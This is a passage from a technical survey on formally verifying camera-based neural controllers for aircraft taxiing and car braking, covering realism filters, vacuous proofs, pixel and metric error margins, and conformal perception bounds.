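DAIV and SelfOracle both agreed with the judges less often than a filter that accepted every image would have. The published counts add up to 914 images on which the judges agreed, of which they accepted 819 and rejected 95, so accepting everything would have matched them on 90% of the images. DAIV caught 40 of the 95 invalid images but also rejected 216 that the judges had accepted. SelfOracle caught 29 and rejected 107 that the judges had accepted.

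The results for Sinvad and Feature Perturbations matter most here, because these two tools alter images through a generator. The judges rejected 26 of the 369 images from these tools, and both filters accepted all 26. On ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, neither filter rejected any images. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a VAE trained on such rich data learns so many low-level features that it can reconstruct almost anything, including an incoherent patchwork of parts.

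The filters were often too strict about simple images. Of the 93 digits from the tool DeepXplore on which the judges agreed, DAIV rejected 65 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't. Many of these digits had grey backgrounds, while the training digits all had black ones. The judges only had to recognise a digit, so rejecting digits with grey backgrounds as unrealistic was reasonable.

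The same strictness probably inflated Dola and colleagues' earlier estimate, made with DAIV, that 42% of the tests from three tools were invalid. One of the tools was DLFuzz. Riccio and Tonella's judges agreed on 99 of its digits and accepted all of them, but DAIV rejected 59.

Testers still rely on these filters. *XMutant* (2025) checks its test images with SelfOracle, which it says agrees with human judges, but also has people check the images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures and learns from human labels on selected images. It reports significantly better results than reconstruction error alone.

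### Proving a property over the densest images

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) builds the likelihood filter into the verifier's input region, so the verifier does not need to evaluate a separate score. It uses a flow as the generator and restricts the proof to the images with the highest density under the flow, for example the set that holds the top 1% of the probability.

The set of images whose density under a normalizing flow exceeds a threshold normally has a complicated shape. It becomes simpler if the flow uses only layers whose determinant is the same for every image, because an image's density then depends only on the density of its latent vector. If the latents follow a Laplace distribution, their density falls as the sum of their absolute values grows. The density threshold then becomes a limit on that sum, which a verifier can handle as linear inequalities.

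The experiment used handwritten digits of 10 × 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit and a classifier that was about 90% accurate. The property required the classifier to be confident whenever it recognised a 7, and likewise for an 8. The counterexamples looked like noise when the verifier could choose any pixel values, but like a 7 and an 8 when it could choose only from the top 1% of the flow's images. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often the flow's counterexamples are realistic.

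Abu Zaid and colleagues found that verifiers tend to pick extreme points of the allowed region, and that the images there often look wrong even when the region contains only the 1% of probability with the highest density. As a rough example, take a flow with 100 unit-scale Laplace latents. The sum of their absolute values averages 100, and the densest 1% of the probability lies where the sum is below about 78. The verifier can set one latent to 78 and the other 99 to zero. In a random draw, the largest of the 100 latents is usually around 5, and the chance that a given latent reaches 78 is about 10⁻³⁴. The flow was therefore trained on nothing like that point, although the density there is higher than at 99% of random draws.

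They got better images with a different latent distribution that puts more probability near the centre, and they call for more research on how to calibrate these regions. But a better latent distribution would not answer the objections to density itself. Nalisnick and colleagues saw foreign images score higher under flows with a constant determinant, the type VeriFlow uses. A successful proof over the top 1% would also leave out 99% of the images the flow draws.

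### How many artifacts survive a good filter

Suppose a verifier finds 1,000 counterexamples for the braking system, and 950 of them are artifacts. A filter catches 90% of artifacts and wrongly rejects 5% of real images. These numbers are invented, but they are more favorable to the filter than most of the results above.

| | Before the filter | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 950 | 855 | 95 |
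| Real hazards | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 857.5 | 142.5 |

The engineer now has about 143 images to check instead of 1,000, but 95 of them are still artifacts. The filter has raised the share of real hazards from 5% to 33%. If half of the original counterexamples had been real, the same filter would have left fewer than 10% artifacts. So the filter's usefulness depends on how many of the verifier's counterexamples are artifacts. Shrinking the latents beforehand can lower that number, but Merabishvili and colleagues still found some invalid failures after doing so.

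The 90% figure would normally come from a test on randomly generated images. Counterexamples are not random, and including the filter in the search condition selects for artifacts that pass it. If the filter caught only half of the artifacts among the counterexamples, 475 artifacts would remain, and they would make up about 91% of the counterexamples that passed.

Saving 143 images is useful for sorting, but a proof would require the filter to reject every artifact on which the controller fails. The verifier's bounds would also have to be tight enough to show that it does.

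### Real images that the filter rejects

In the example, the filter discarded 2 or 3 of the 50 real hazards. When the filter is used only to sort images, an engineer can limit this loss by looking at a random sample of the rejected ones. When the filter is part of the property, the loss is harder to notice because the proof covers only images that score at least τ, and the verifier never reports a hazard with a lower score.

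Some real images will always fall below the threshold. Che and colleagues, for example, set theirs to accept 95% of valid images, so it rejects one in 20. The controller might handle one rejected image in 20 safely if the rejections were spread evenly. But a filter trained mostly on ordinary scenes will reject unusual ones, and all the images from one drive may share the same glare or fog. A 5% rejection rate can therefore mean that the filter rejects nearly every image from one drive in 20, and the proof would not cover those drives.

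In Riccio and Tonella's study, a tool called DeepJanus redrew house numbers in black and white. The judges agreed that 46 of the redrawn images were valid, but both filters rejected all 46. A filter trained on daytime images may likewise reject images of a runway at dusk, even though aircraft do land then.

As with the latent box, an engineer should fix the threshold before running the verifier, report how many held-out camera images it rejects, and look at those images, especially if they come from a few drives or one kind of weather. Another option is to check rare images separately. Abu Zaid and colleagues used the verifier to check whether the classifier became less confident in a band of low-density images, and found odd but recognisable digits on which it was far too confident.

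An engineer could also run the filter in the car and have the car slow down whenever an image scores below τ. The car would then rely on the proof only for images that meet the proof's realism condition, although the generator may be unable to produce some camera images that pass the filter. The difficulty is false alarms. At 20 images a second, a filter that rejects 5% of real images would raise about one every second. Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, which would mean about one every eight minutes, but at that setting it accepted 66 of the 95 images that people had rejected.

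## How can a proof succeed and still say little about the real camera?

A realism filter excludes strange images from verification. If the filter is too strict, it can exclude every image, and the proof then succeeds whatever the controller does.

### Conditions that never hold

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The standard example, from Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, is a specification that requires a grant to eventually follow every request. A system satisfies this specification vacuously, in their terms, if nobody ever sends a request, even if the part that issues grants is broken.

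Beer and colleagues showed in 1997 how to detect vacuity automatically for a limited class of specifications. Their method also produces a witness, a run of the system that meets the specification and contains a request. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much broader class. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers, which test a design against a specification, now routinely check for vacuity after a successful proof.

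The filtered property from the previous section has the same form: if R(G(s, z)) ≥ τ, then the next state is safe. Suppose an engineer sets τ = 0.65 because camera images usually score above 0.7, but no generated image in the latent box scores above 0.62. No image meets the condition, so the verifier reports every cell as safe, and it would do the same for a controller that always steers hard right.

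The condition can also fail in only some states, which is harder to notice. If no image in a cell passes the filter, an analysis that applies the condition literally finds no command for that cell and therefore no next state. Suppose this happens in every state more than 6 metres from the centreline. The analysis can't follow the aircraft any farther out, so it reports that the aircraft never reaches the runway's edge at 10 metres.

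*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test for control systems. For each condition, the engineer writes a second formula stating that the condition never holds, then checks whether the system's behaviour satisfies it. For the filter, that means checking whether R(G(s, z)) < τ for every state s in a cell and every latent vector z in the box. If the verifier proves this, the safety result for that cell is vacuous. A single latent vector whose image passes the filter shows that the result is not vacuous, and random sampling will often find one. Someone still has to look at that image, because the filter may have accepted an artifact.

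### Conditions that hold for almost no real images

The published taxiing and braking proofs have no realism filter, and their latent boxes are not empty, so they pass this test. But they apply to a real machine only if its camera images are close enough to the generated ones that the controller responds in nearly the same way, and the property does not include this condition. If almost no camera images meet it, the guarantee is vacuous in practice, although the proof is correct.

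A verifier can't detect practical vacuity from the property alone, because no formula describes the set of real images. Practical vacuity is also a matter of degree. A proof that covers 60% of the images a camera takes on a dry runway is useful and one that covers 0.1% is not, but there is no agreed threshold between them.

Geng and colleagues point out that a generator needs to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. A generator that draws the sky badly may therefore still support a useful proof, while one that gets only four pixels of the centreline wrong may not. An error margin can specify how close the match must be, but using one has a drawback.

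### Why a worse generator can be easier to verify

Suppose the taxiing controller estimates the aircraft's position and heading perfectly on a clean runway. On images with skid marks, it always estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The steering rule then gives a constant steering angle of 0.74 × 5 = 3.7 degrees. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft follows a circle about 77 metres in radius. If it starts on the centreline, it reaches the runway's edge after about 40 metres, or 8 seconds, so a 50-metre stretch of skid marks is enough to make it leave the runway.

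Suppose a generator can draw both clean runway and skid marks. The verifier may choose skid marks at every step, and the circle then takes the aircraft off the runway from any starting position, so the verifier can't prove any cell safe. If a second generator can't draw skid marks, the verifier can prove safety from every start that leaves the aircraft room to turn back. The less complete generator gives the stronger verification result, even though the real aircraft still leaves the runway when it meets skid marks.

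Removing some of the images a generator can draw in a state never makes a safe cell unsafe. In the extreme case, the generator draws one clean image per state. No generator that can also draw other images in addition to these will have more safe cells, and the verifier's bounds will usually be tighter with the single image because there are no latents to allow for. If that image is also the one the controller reads most accurately, the proof shows only that the steering rule works when perception does.

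A generator tuned to the proof could make it even easier without drawing anything like a runway. It would only need to produce pixel patterns from which the controller happens to compute the right position. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by fitting their image model only to camera frames, never to the controller or the verification.

A bad generator can also lower the verified share, because its artifacts cause spurious failures. The share can therefore rise or fall as the generator gets worse, and it doesn't measure how safe the machine is.

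The skid marks are an invented case, although Katz and colleagues name them as a kind of variation that proofs about pixel noise miss. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports the one similar test, which used the X-Plane flight simulator and a different taxiing network, built by Boeing. The team drew a tyre mark on the runway, found that it had a negligible effect, and removed it from the experiment.

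Other conditions did matter. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs with random starting positions, times of day and weather. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It managed this in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It veered off completely around 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed and hid the markings. Performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, but the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position and heading, the aircraft passed in every failure case they had found, so all the failures came from the network's estimates.

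If a generator is trained on a single 200-metre stretch, like that of Katz and colleagues, its training images include no crossing runway. If they were all taken around noon, they include no long shadows either. A proof about the Boeing network that used such a generator in place of the camera could have succeeded without covering either failure. It is unknown whether the network that Katz and colleagues verified has the same weaknesses.

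### The generator that left out the dashes

Katz and colleagues nearly used a generator of this kind for their proof, the small network that appeared to draw only the stretches between centreline dashes. By their recall measure, its images were generally farther from the training images than those of the network they chose. Its worst match was missing large parts of a dash, while the other network's worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

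They did not report what the verifier would have found with the rejected network. The comparison worked because the training images contained dashes. It could not have revealed a missing shadow or crossing runway if the training images had lacked those too.

### Verified cells and fidelity on the braking grid

On the grey-image version of the braking system, Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 of 10,000 cells, and Akinwande and colleagues later verified 6,536. Of those 6,536 cells, 3,774 needed a backward step, in which the verifier computes which states could still lead to a collision and then shows that the car can't be in any of them. Both groups used the same released generator, so the increase came entirely from better analysis and did not widen the set of images considered.

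By the stopping-distance calculation, even a controller that always knew the exact distance could have at most about 6,700 cells verified. The controller with a camera reached 98% of that limit. That is impressive for a network that has to estimate distances from pictures, but much less so if the proof covered only about one picture for each distance.

Akinwande and colleagues measured how much the generator's pictures resemble simulated camera frames. Their main score is structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images through a small window, here 7 × 7 pixels, that slides across both. For a window with average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy between the two images x and y, the score is

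*SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)],*

where C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. The first factor in each half compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. The final score is the average over all windows.

The braking generator scored 0.449 on 2,487 frames from 50 simulated drives. A picture with the right brightness everywhere but no detail could score higher. Its covariance with the real frame is zero, so each window scores C₂ / (σ_y² + C₂), where σ_y is the real frame's standard deviation in that window. This gives 0.9 where the real frame is nearly uniform (σ_y = 0.01) and 0.08 where it has some detail (σ_y = 0.1). If half the windows were of each kind, the blank picture would average 0.49.

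| System | Generator | Parameters | SSIM | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, grey | Small network of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.849 | Not comparable |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 |
| Braking, grey | Model of Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.713 | Not reported |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.489 | None, too large to analyse |
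| Braking, colour | Model of Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 so far |

The generator with the lowest score in this table has the most verified cells. That alone proves little, because the colour system has a different controller and 1,825 of its cells are still undecided. But ranking the two systems only by verified share would put the less faithful one first.

The score of 0.449, like the root-mean-square error, may somewhat understate the generator's quality because the test frames vary. But the grey model of Akinwande and colleagues also produced a single picture per distance for this test and reached 0.713, so a fixed picture can score much higher.

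The score describes only the GAN's images at the centre of the latent box. But the box is so small that these images should represent everything the proof covers well, unless the generator is extremely sensitive near zero.

The same grid contains another sign that the verified share reflects the difficulty of the analysis rather than the car's safety. Cai and colleagues reran the verification with a controller that brakes less often.

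| Brake updates per second | Cells with a simulated collision | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 |

The car performed slightly worse each time the update rate dropped, with 4.4% more unsafe cells at 5 updates per second than at 20, but the number of verified cells more than doubled. With fewer, longer steps, the analysis rounds to the grid less often, so it loses less precision.

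### From simulator frames to camera frames

All these scores compare generated images with simulated ones, so a generator could reproduce its training frames perfectly and still miss much of what a real camera records.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this second gap with a small indoor car and a simulated copy of the car and its tracks. The SSIM between simulated frames and matching real frames was 0.21 for scenes with obstacles and 0.23 for lane markings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.449 above because the images and setup differ.

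In the driving experiments, one system steered directly from camera images. In a room it had not seen in training, the real car drove off the track in all 3 runs, while the simulated car completed all 3. On a harder course in the familiar room, the simulated car failed in all 5 runs and the real one in none. A second system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor, failed in 4 of 8 real runs and in none of 8 simulated ones. When the researchers gave that system the true obstacle positions, it succeeded every time in both settings, so the real failures came from perception errors that did not show up in simulation.

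The study used few runs and a small car, and the researchers say their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, perhaps larger or smaller, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of gaps between simulation and reality. They use "false confidence" for cases where a simulator is easier than reality and hides failures, which is the practical effect of a vacuous guarantee. They also warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will give the same pass or fail results. Likewise, a rise in a generator's SSIM from 0.449 to 0.713 is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the controller would make the same mistakes on generated and real images.

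### Does the proof add anything to simulation?

Cai and colleagues defend such proofs as going beyond simulation and tests, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose a failure takes up one ten-thousandth of a cell's combinations of states and latents. The 5,000 random simulations they run per cell would miss it about 61% of the time. A proof would not miss it, and would also cover every sequence of latents over the whole run.

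This advantage was small on the braking grid. Simulation had left 6,537 cells that might be safe. After 1,043 hours of GPU time, Akinwande and colleagues had proved 6,536 of them safe and found a collision in the other through further simulation. Random testing had been right about nearly every cell, though nobody could have known that without the proof. The result could differ for a system with rarer failures.

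The defence is strongest when the alternative is random testing on the same generator, since a proof covers every image that such tests could draw. But tests in a full simulator can include conditions the generator lacks. Fremont and colleagues varied the hour and the weather, and in a few thousand runs they found the shadow and the crossing runway, which a proof over a narrow generator would leave out. An engineer with a limited budget has reason to do both, and to run the varied tests before choosing the generator's training images so that they include the conditions that cause failures.

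### Testing a proof for vacuity

Someone who receives a finished proof can test how much it covers by planting a known fault in the controller and running the verifier again. Take the four centreline pixels from the earlier example, whose brightness adds up to 3.6 with a dash and 1.6 without. The engineer adds to the steering angle

*20 × max(0, sum − 2.6) degrees,*

which is zero on bare asphalt and 20 degrees when a dash is in view. This is a single extra unit of a kind that verifiers already handle.

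The faulty controller is dangerous on a real runway, so the proof should now fail and give the engineer a concrete counterexample that shows a dash. If the proof still succeeds, the generator never draws a full dash from the latent box. The network that Katz and colleagues rejected would probably have failed this test. A cruder fault, such as reversed steering, would not have exposed that network's flaw, because the aircraft would leave the runway on any image. The cruder test is still worth running because it catches literal vacuity and mistakes in the verification code.

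An inconclusive result doesn't count as passing. The planted fault may only have loosened the bounds, and the generator may still draw no dash.

Planted faults test only for conditions that someone thought of, but camera images with known states can reveal others. With the method of Katz and colleagues, the engineer can run the controller on a real photograph taken in a cell and check whether the controller's steering angle falls inside the interval computed for that cell. If it does, the proof covers the aircraft's next step, whether or not the generator could have produced the photograph; otherwise, the proof does not apply to that step. This check requires no search through the latents, but it doesn't carry over directly to the later methods that keep state and command linked.

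As with a realism filter, the engineer should report the share of photographs that pass separately for each condition.

An engineer should also report how much the controller's output varies over the latent box in a single state, and how much it varies over camera images of that state. Suppose that at a true distance of 30 metres the network's estimates range from 29.98 to 30.01 metres over the box, but from 28.5 to 31.9 metres on photographs taken in different light. The proof then covers perception errors of up to 2 centimetres, while the car makes errors of nearly 2 metres. Small variation over the box can also mean that the network ignores the weather, as a good network should, but then its estimates would vary just as little on the photographs.

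## Can an error margin extend the proof to the real camera?

When a controller makes larger errors on photographs than on generated images, an engineer can widen the property to allow for the difference. The verifier then has to prove safety for every image within some distance ε of a generated one. If ε is large enough, this set also contains the real images, so the proof covers the camera.

### From an assumption to a proof

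Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, worked this out for an aircraft on a runway, a car in a lane, a small physical racing car and a drone. They assume that

*sup over s, ξ of inf over z of ‖h(s, ξ) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.*

For a single photograph h(s, ξ), the inner part finds the latent vector whose image is closest and measures the distance between the two images. The outer part takes the largest such distance over all states and environments. So the assumption is that every photograph the camera can take is within ε of some image generated for the same state.

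Let S_t be the set of states the real machine could be in t steps after starting at s₀, whatever the environment does. Let Ŝ_t be the set a verifier computes by taking every state s it has reached so far and every z in the latent box, and giving the controller every image within ε of G(s, z). Ma and colleagues' first theorem is that Ŝ_t always contains S_t. One can prove it by induction on t.

1. At the start, both sets contain only s₀.
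2. Suppose Ŝ_t contains S_t, and pick any state s′ that the real machine could reach at the next step. It gets there from some s in S_t by taking a photograph x = h(s, ξ) and moving to s′ = f(s, C(x)).
3. Since s is in S_t, it is also in Ŝ_t.
4. By the assumption, some z gives an image within ε of x. (A closest image exists because the box is closed and the generator is continuous.) The verifier has therefore given the controller x itself in state s.
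5. The computed set for the next step then contains f(s, C(x)), which is s′. This works for every s′, so Ŝ_{t+1} contains S_{t+1}, and the argument repeats.

If all the computed states are safe, every state the real machine can reach is safe too. The verifier may overestimate the set of reachable states, since a larger set still contains the real one. The error margin extends the proof to a photograph that differs from every generated image by one shade of grey, which a plain latent-space proof leaves out. It also covers a photograph that needs a latent value outside the box, though this may require a larger ε.

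### The price of sampling the starts

Ma and colleagues run this analysis from a random sample of starting states instead of all of them. If N starts are drawn independently and the verifier proves V of them safe, their second theorem is that

*Pr(a new start is safe) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),*

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample. They use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.69, the subtracted term is √(3.69/4,000), or 0.030. A controller verified from 95% of the sampled starts therefore gets a guarantee of about 92%.

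Reducing the margin from 3 points to 1.5 would take 8,000 starts, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million. The formula is also loose near 100%. If the verifier proves all 2,000 starts safe, the formula gives a lower bound of 97%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 99.85%.

Ma and colleagues call the result semi-probabilistic because it allows some starts to fail but covers every environment for the others. The 3 points account only for sampling the starts. The formula does not allow for ε being wrong, and checking more starts would not reveal that error.

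### Testing the assumption

To test the assumption, Ma and colleagues trained generators with between 2 and 64 latents. For each photograph or simulator frame in a separate test set, they searched for the latent vector that gave the smallest mean squared error, adjusting it step by step to reduce the error. The average error fell quickly in all four settings as they added latents.

This test is pessimistic about each image, as they say, because the search may miss the best latent vector. But it is optimistic in a more important way, because the theorem needs the largest error over all possible images and they report the average over the test images. If one 128-pixel image in 1,000 had a mean squared error of 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 3.6, it would add only 0.0001 to the average.

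Reporting the largest test error, measured as the distance from a test image to the nearest generated image, would help, but it would give only a lower bound on ε. No finite set of images can prove an upper bound. Even if all 1,002 held-out taxiing images lay within ε, up to 0.3% of new ones could still lie outside it, by the same calculation as for the latent box. If those images were scattered at random, at least one would appear in up to 4.7% of taxi runs with 16 images each, and in up to about half of braking runs with 238 images each.

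Little real data may be available. For the racing car, Ma and colleagues took 400 photographs in a miniature city, labelled the states by hand, and used them to adapt a generator they had trained in a simulator. An error in a hand label also adds to ε, because the generator then has to reproduce the photograph from the wrong state label.

The conference paper gives no value for ε and refers readers to an extended version for detailed settings. It describes bounding the controller's output and then the next states, step by step, but doesn't mention widening the images. If the runs used no margin, the published percentages apply to the camera only if ε is zero, meaning that a generator with 10 latents can reproduce every photograph exactly.

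### How large would the margin be?

The fidelity scores of Akinwande and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the margin would need to be. A root-mean-square error is an error per pixel value, so multiplying it by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a Euclidean distance for the whole image.

| Generator | Values per image | Error per value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, small network of Katz and colleagues | 128 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
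| Taxiing, best model of Akinwande and colleagues | 128 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Braking, grey, GAN of Cai and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.186 | 6.0 |
| Braking, grey, model of Akinwande and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.167 | 5.3 |
| Braking, colour, GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,072 | 0.191 | 10.6 |
| Braking, colour, model of Akinwande and colleagues | 3,072 | 0.118 | 6.5 |

Akinwande and colleagues put all images on a scale from 0 to 1 before scoring them. Many networks, including the path-following generators of Ma and colleagues, use a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. An engineer has to express ε on the scale the controller uses, or the margin will be wrong by a factor of two.

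None of these distances bounds ε. Akinwande and colleagues set the GANs' latents to the centre of their range, whereas the assumption allows the best latent for each image. Another latent might bring the taxiing generator closer, for instance by putting the dash in the right place, so 0.46 may be too high for a typical image. The braking generator's latent box is so small that changing the latents would probably reduce the distance very little.

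The distances may also be much too low, because they are averages over simulated frames, while ε has to cover the worst image a real camera could take. In addition, the small taxiing network learned from a larger one that had trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images.

The recall search of Katz and colleagues measures the distance for each image better than a step-by-step search, which can get stuck. ε must be at least the largest distance it finds. They found the worst match near the edge of the state space, which suggests letting ε vary from state to state, with a larger value only where the generator matches real images poorly. The proof above allows this because it uses the margin only at the machine's current state.

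### What else fits inside the margin

A margin covers every image within its distance, including those with errors no generator or camera would make. Within a distance of 0.46, every pixel of a taxiing image could change by 10 of 256 shades of grey, or the four centreline pixels in the earlier example could each change by 0.23, nearly half the difference between asphalt and paint.

A distance of 6 allows far larger changes. Since 6² = 36, it is enough to turn a 6 × 6 block of pixels from black to white, or to change a 10 × 10 block by 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. The braking images have only 32 × 32 pixels. If the obstacle fits in such a block, the images that the verifier must cover include one without the obstacle. No controller that relies on the camera for distance could then pass verification from a state where the car must brake to avoid a collision.

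Even the smaller margin can produce unrealistic counterexamples, because a verifier searches for the most harmful change, which generators rarely make. Suppose a pixel change in the most sensitive direction moves the taxiing network's position estimate by 10 metres per unit of Euclidean distance. This number is invented, but the comparison holds for any value. A change of 0.46 in that direction moves the estimate by 4.6 metres and the steering by 3.4 degrees. A random change of the same size mostly points in other directions. With 128 pixels, its typical effect on the estimate is smaller by a factor of √128, about 11, or around 0.4 metres. For a 1,024-pixel image the factor is 32.

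Katz and colleagues describe earlier research that used sequences of small pixel disturbances to make a taxiing network steer off the runway. They left combining latent variables with pixel noise for future work.

A margin large enough to cover the images the generator misses can bring back counterexamples that no camera would produce, while a smaller margin leaves real images out of the proof. Better generators reduce the problem, but the most faithful colour braking model in the table still has a typical distance of 6.5.

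A pixel margin also undoes much of the saving in computation. In the taxiing system, it adds a disturbance for each of the 128 pixels to the verifier's four inputs, and the verifier has to allow for new disturbances at every step. Measuring the largest error in any single pixel instead of the Euclidean distance doesn't help much, because if the generator draws a sharp line one pixel too far to the left, some pixels are wrong by the full contrast of the line. The margin then has to allow an error that large in every pixel.

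### Measuring the margin in metres

The controllers in the taxiing and braking systems use the image only to estimate a few numbers, so the margin can apply to those numbers. Let N(x) be the network's estimate from image x. The new assumption is that for every state s and environment ξ, some z in the box puts N(G(s, z)) within η of N(h(s, ξ)).

The proof works as before. In step 4, the verifier may not have covered the real photograph itself, but it has covered the estimate made from it. That is enough because the command depends only on the estimate (and, in the braking system, the car's true speed).

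For the taxiing aircraft, this adds two numbers, instead of 128, to the verification at each step. A margin of half a metre in position and 1 degree in heading widens the steering interval by 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1, or 0.81 degrees in each direction. Errors in the generated image don't widen the margin if they don't change the network's output. One can also train the generator to match the controller's actions, as Geng, Li and colleagues do.

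The margin η is specific to one network, so an engineer has to measure it again after retraining. A pixel margin doesn't have this drawback because it depends only on the camera and the generator. The assumption must still hold for every possible photograph, so testing a finite number of them can't establish it.

If the margin is in metres, the proof doesn't need the generator. One can write the estimate as the true value plus an error *v*, bound *v*, and verify the controller for every error within the bound. This proof has no latent box and no generator artifacts. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They argue that worst-case bounds on *v* may be impossible without unrealistic assumptions, so they use bounds that hold with high probability.

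### Bounds from recorded runs

Their method, conformal prediction, needs recordings of complete runs in which the true states are known. Suppose an engineer has 99 runs and writes down the largest perception error in each. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs, so the probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is at most 5%. For N runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the recorded errors are sorted from smallest to largest. Because each run contributes one number, errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

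A single error bound for all states would be needlessly loose where the network is accurate if it is poor elsewhere. Waite and colleagues divide the states into regions and compute a separate bound for each, splitting the 5% failure probability among them. The probability that any error exceeds its region's bound is then at most 5%. If none does, the sets computed by an ordinary worst-case reachability analysis with these bounds contain the machine's whole path, so the path stays inside them with a probability of at least 95%.

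*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) improves the method and tests it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images of 400 × 600 pixels, or 240,000 values, far more than in the systems above. The network was trained on clear images of varying contrast. Blurring the images then caused large errors at some positions and small ones at others.

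They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The table compares their method with an earlier one that sets a separate bound for each time step. Total width is the sum of the widths of the computed position intervals over all 90 steps. The track is 1.8 units long.

| Bounds | Total width | Test runs within bounds | Hours to verify |
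|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| By time step (best of four settings) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |

With seven regions, the total width was 21% smaller than with the best bounds by time step, but verification took five times as long. The verifier has to split the computed set whenever it overlaps two regions, then follow each branch separately.

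*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses error bounds of this general kind to design a controller instead of checking an existing one. It extracts a few numbers from high-resolution colour images, with an error bound that depends on the state. The safety guarantee holds as long as the calibrated bounds hold.

### What a 95% bound gives up

The ranking argument requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The runs must have the same starting states, the same weather in the same proportions, and the same controller. Another controller would take the machine through different states, and Waite and colleagues leave recordings from other controllers to future work. So an engineer has to let the controller drive the real machine, with some protection against crashes, before a proof about it is possible.

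Geng, Waite and colleagues describe their blurred images as a test under distribution shift. The images differed from those used to train the network, but the calibration and test runs were blurred in the same way. The results show that the method works with a network that performs badly on new images, if it has recordings of that performance. They don't show that bounds from sharp images would hold for blurred ones.

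Even with the right recordings, the permitted failures can all fall in one kind of weather. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recorded runs took place in fog and had errors above 10 metres, while the other 960 had errors below 1 metre. The 95% bound is the 951st smallest error, which is below 1 metre, and the guarantee would be correct even if that bound failed on every foggy run. An engineer can set a separate bound for fog, but a 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 foggy runs, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the sorted list of errors. A permitted failure rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 runs.

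With this much data from the real system, one could simply count crashes. If none of 1,500 independent runs crashed, one could say with 95% confidence that the crash rate under those conditions was below 0.2%, which is a stronger statement about safety than 95%. The reachability analysis adds coverage of combinations of errors that no recorded run contained, as long as each error stays within its bound. It also shows where the machine could go and in which states the errors matter most.

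An engineer could combine the generator with recorded runs. The engineer would use the generator to compute the range of estimates in each state, then measure how far the real machine's estimates fall outside that range. Next, the engineer would rank the runs by their largest excess and use the resulting bound as the margin η. The proof would cover every variation the generator can draw, plus whatever excess the recordings contain, with a probability of at least 95%. If the generator drew dashes and skid marks but never fog, a foggy day would appear as a large excess, provided the recordings included one.

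## Do generators without latents, or with physical latents, avoid these failures?

Many of the failures described so far start with latents that have no clear meaning. Two recent designs avoid such latents. Geng and colleagues remove the latents, and Akinwande and colleagues replace them with a physical quantity, the height of the sun.

### One image per state

The generator of Geng and colleagues, which they call a deterministic world model, takes only the state as input and always produces the same image for a given state. It is a small network, with about 31,000 parameters calculated from the layer sizes they list, and it turns two state variables into a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image.

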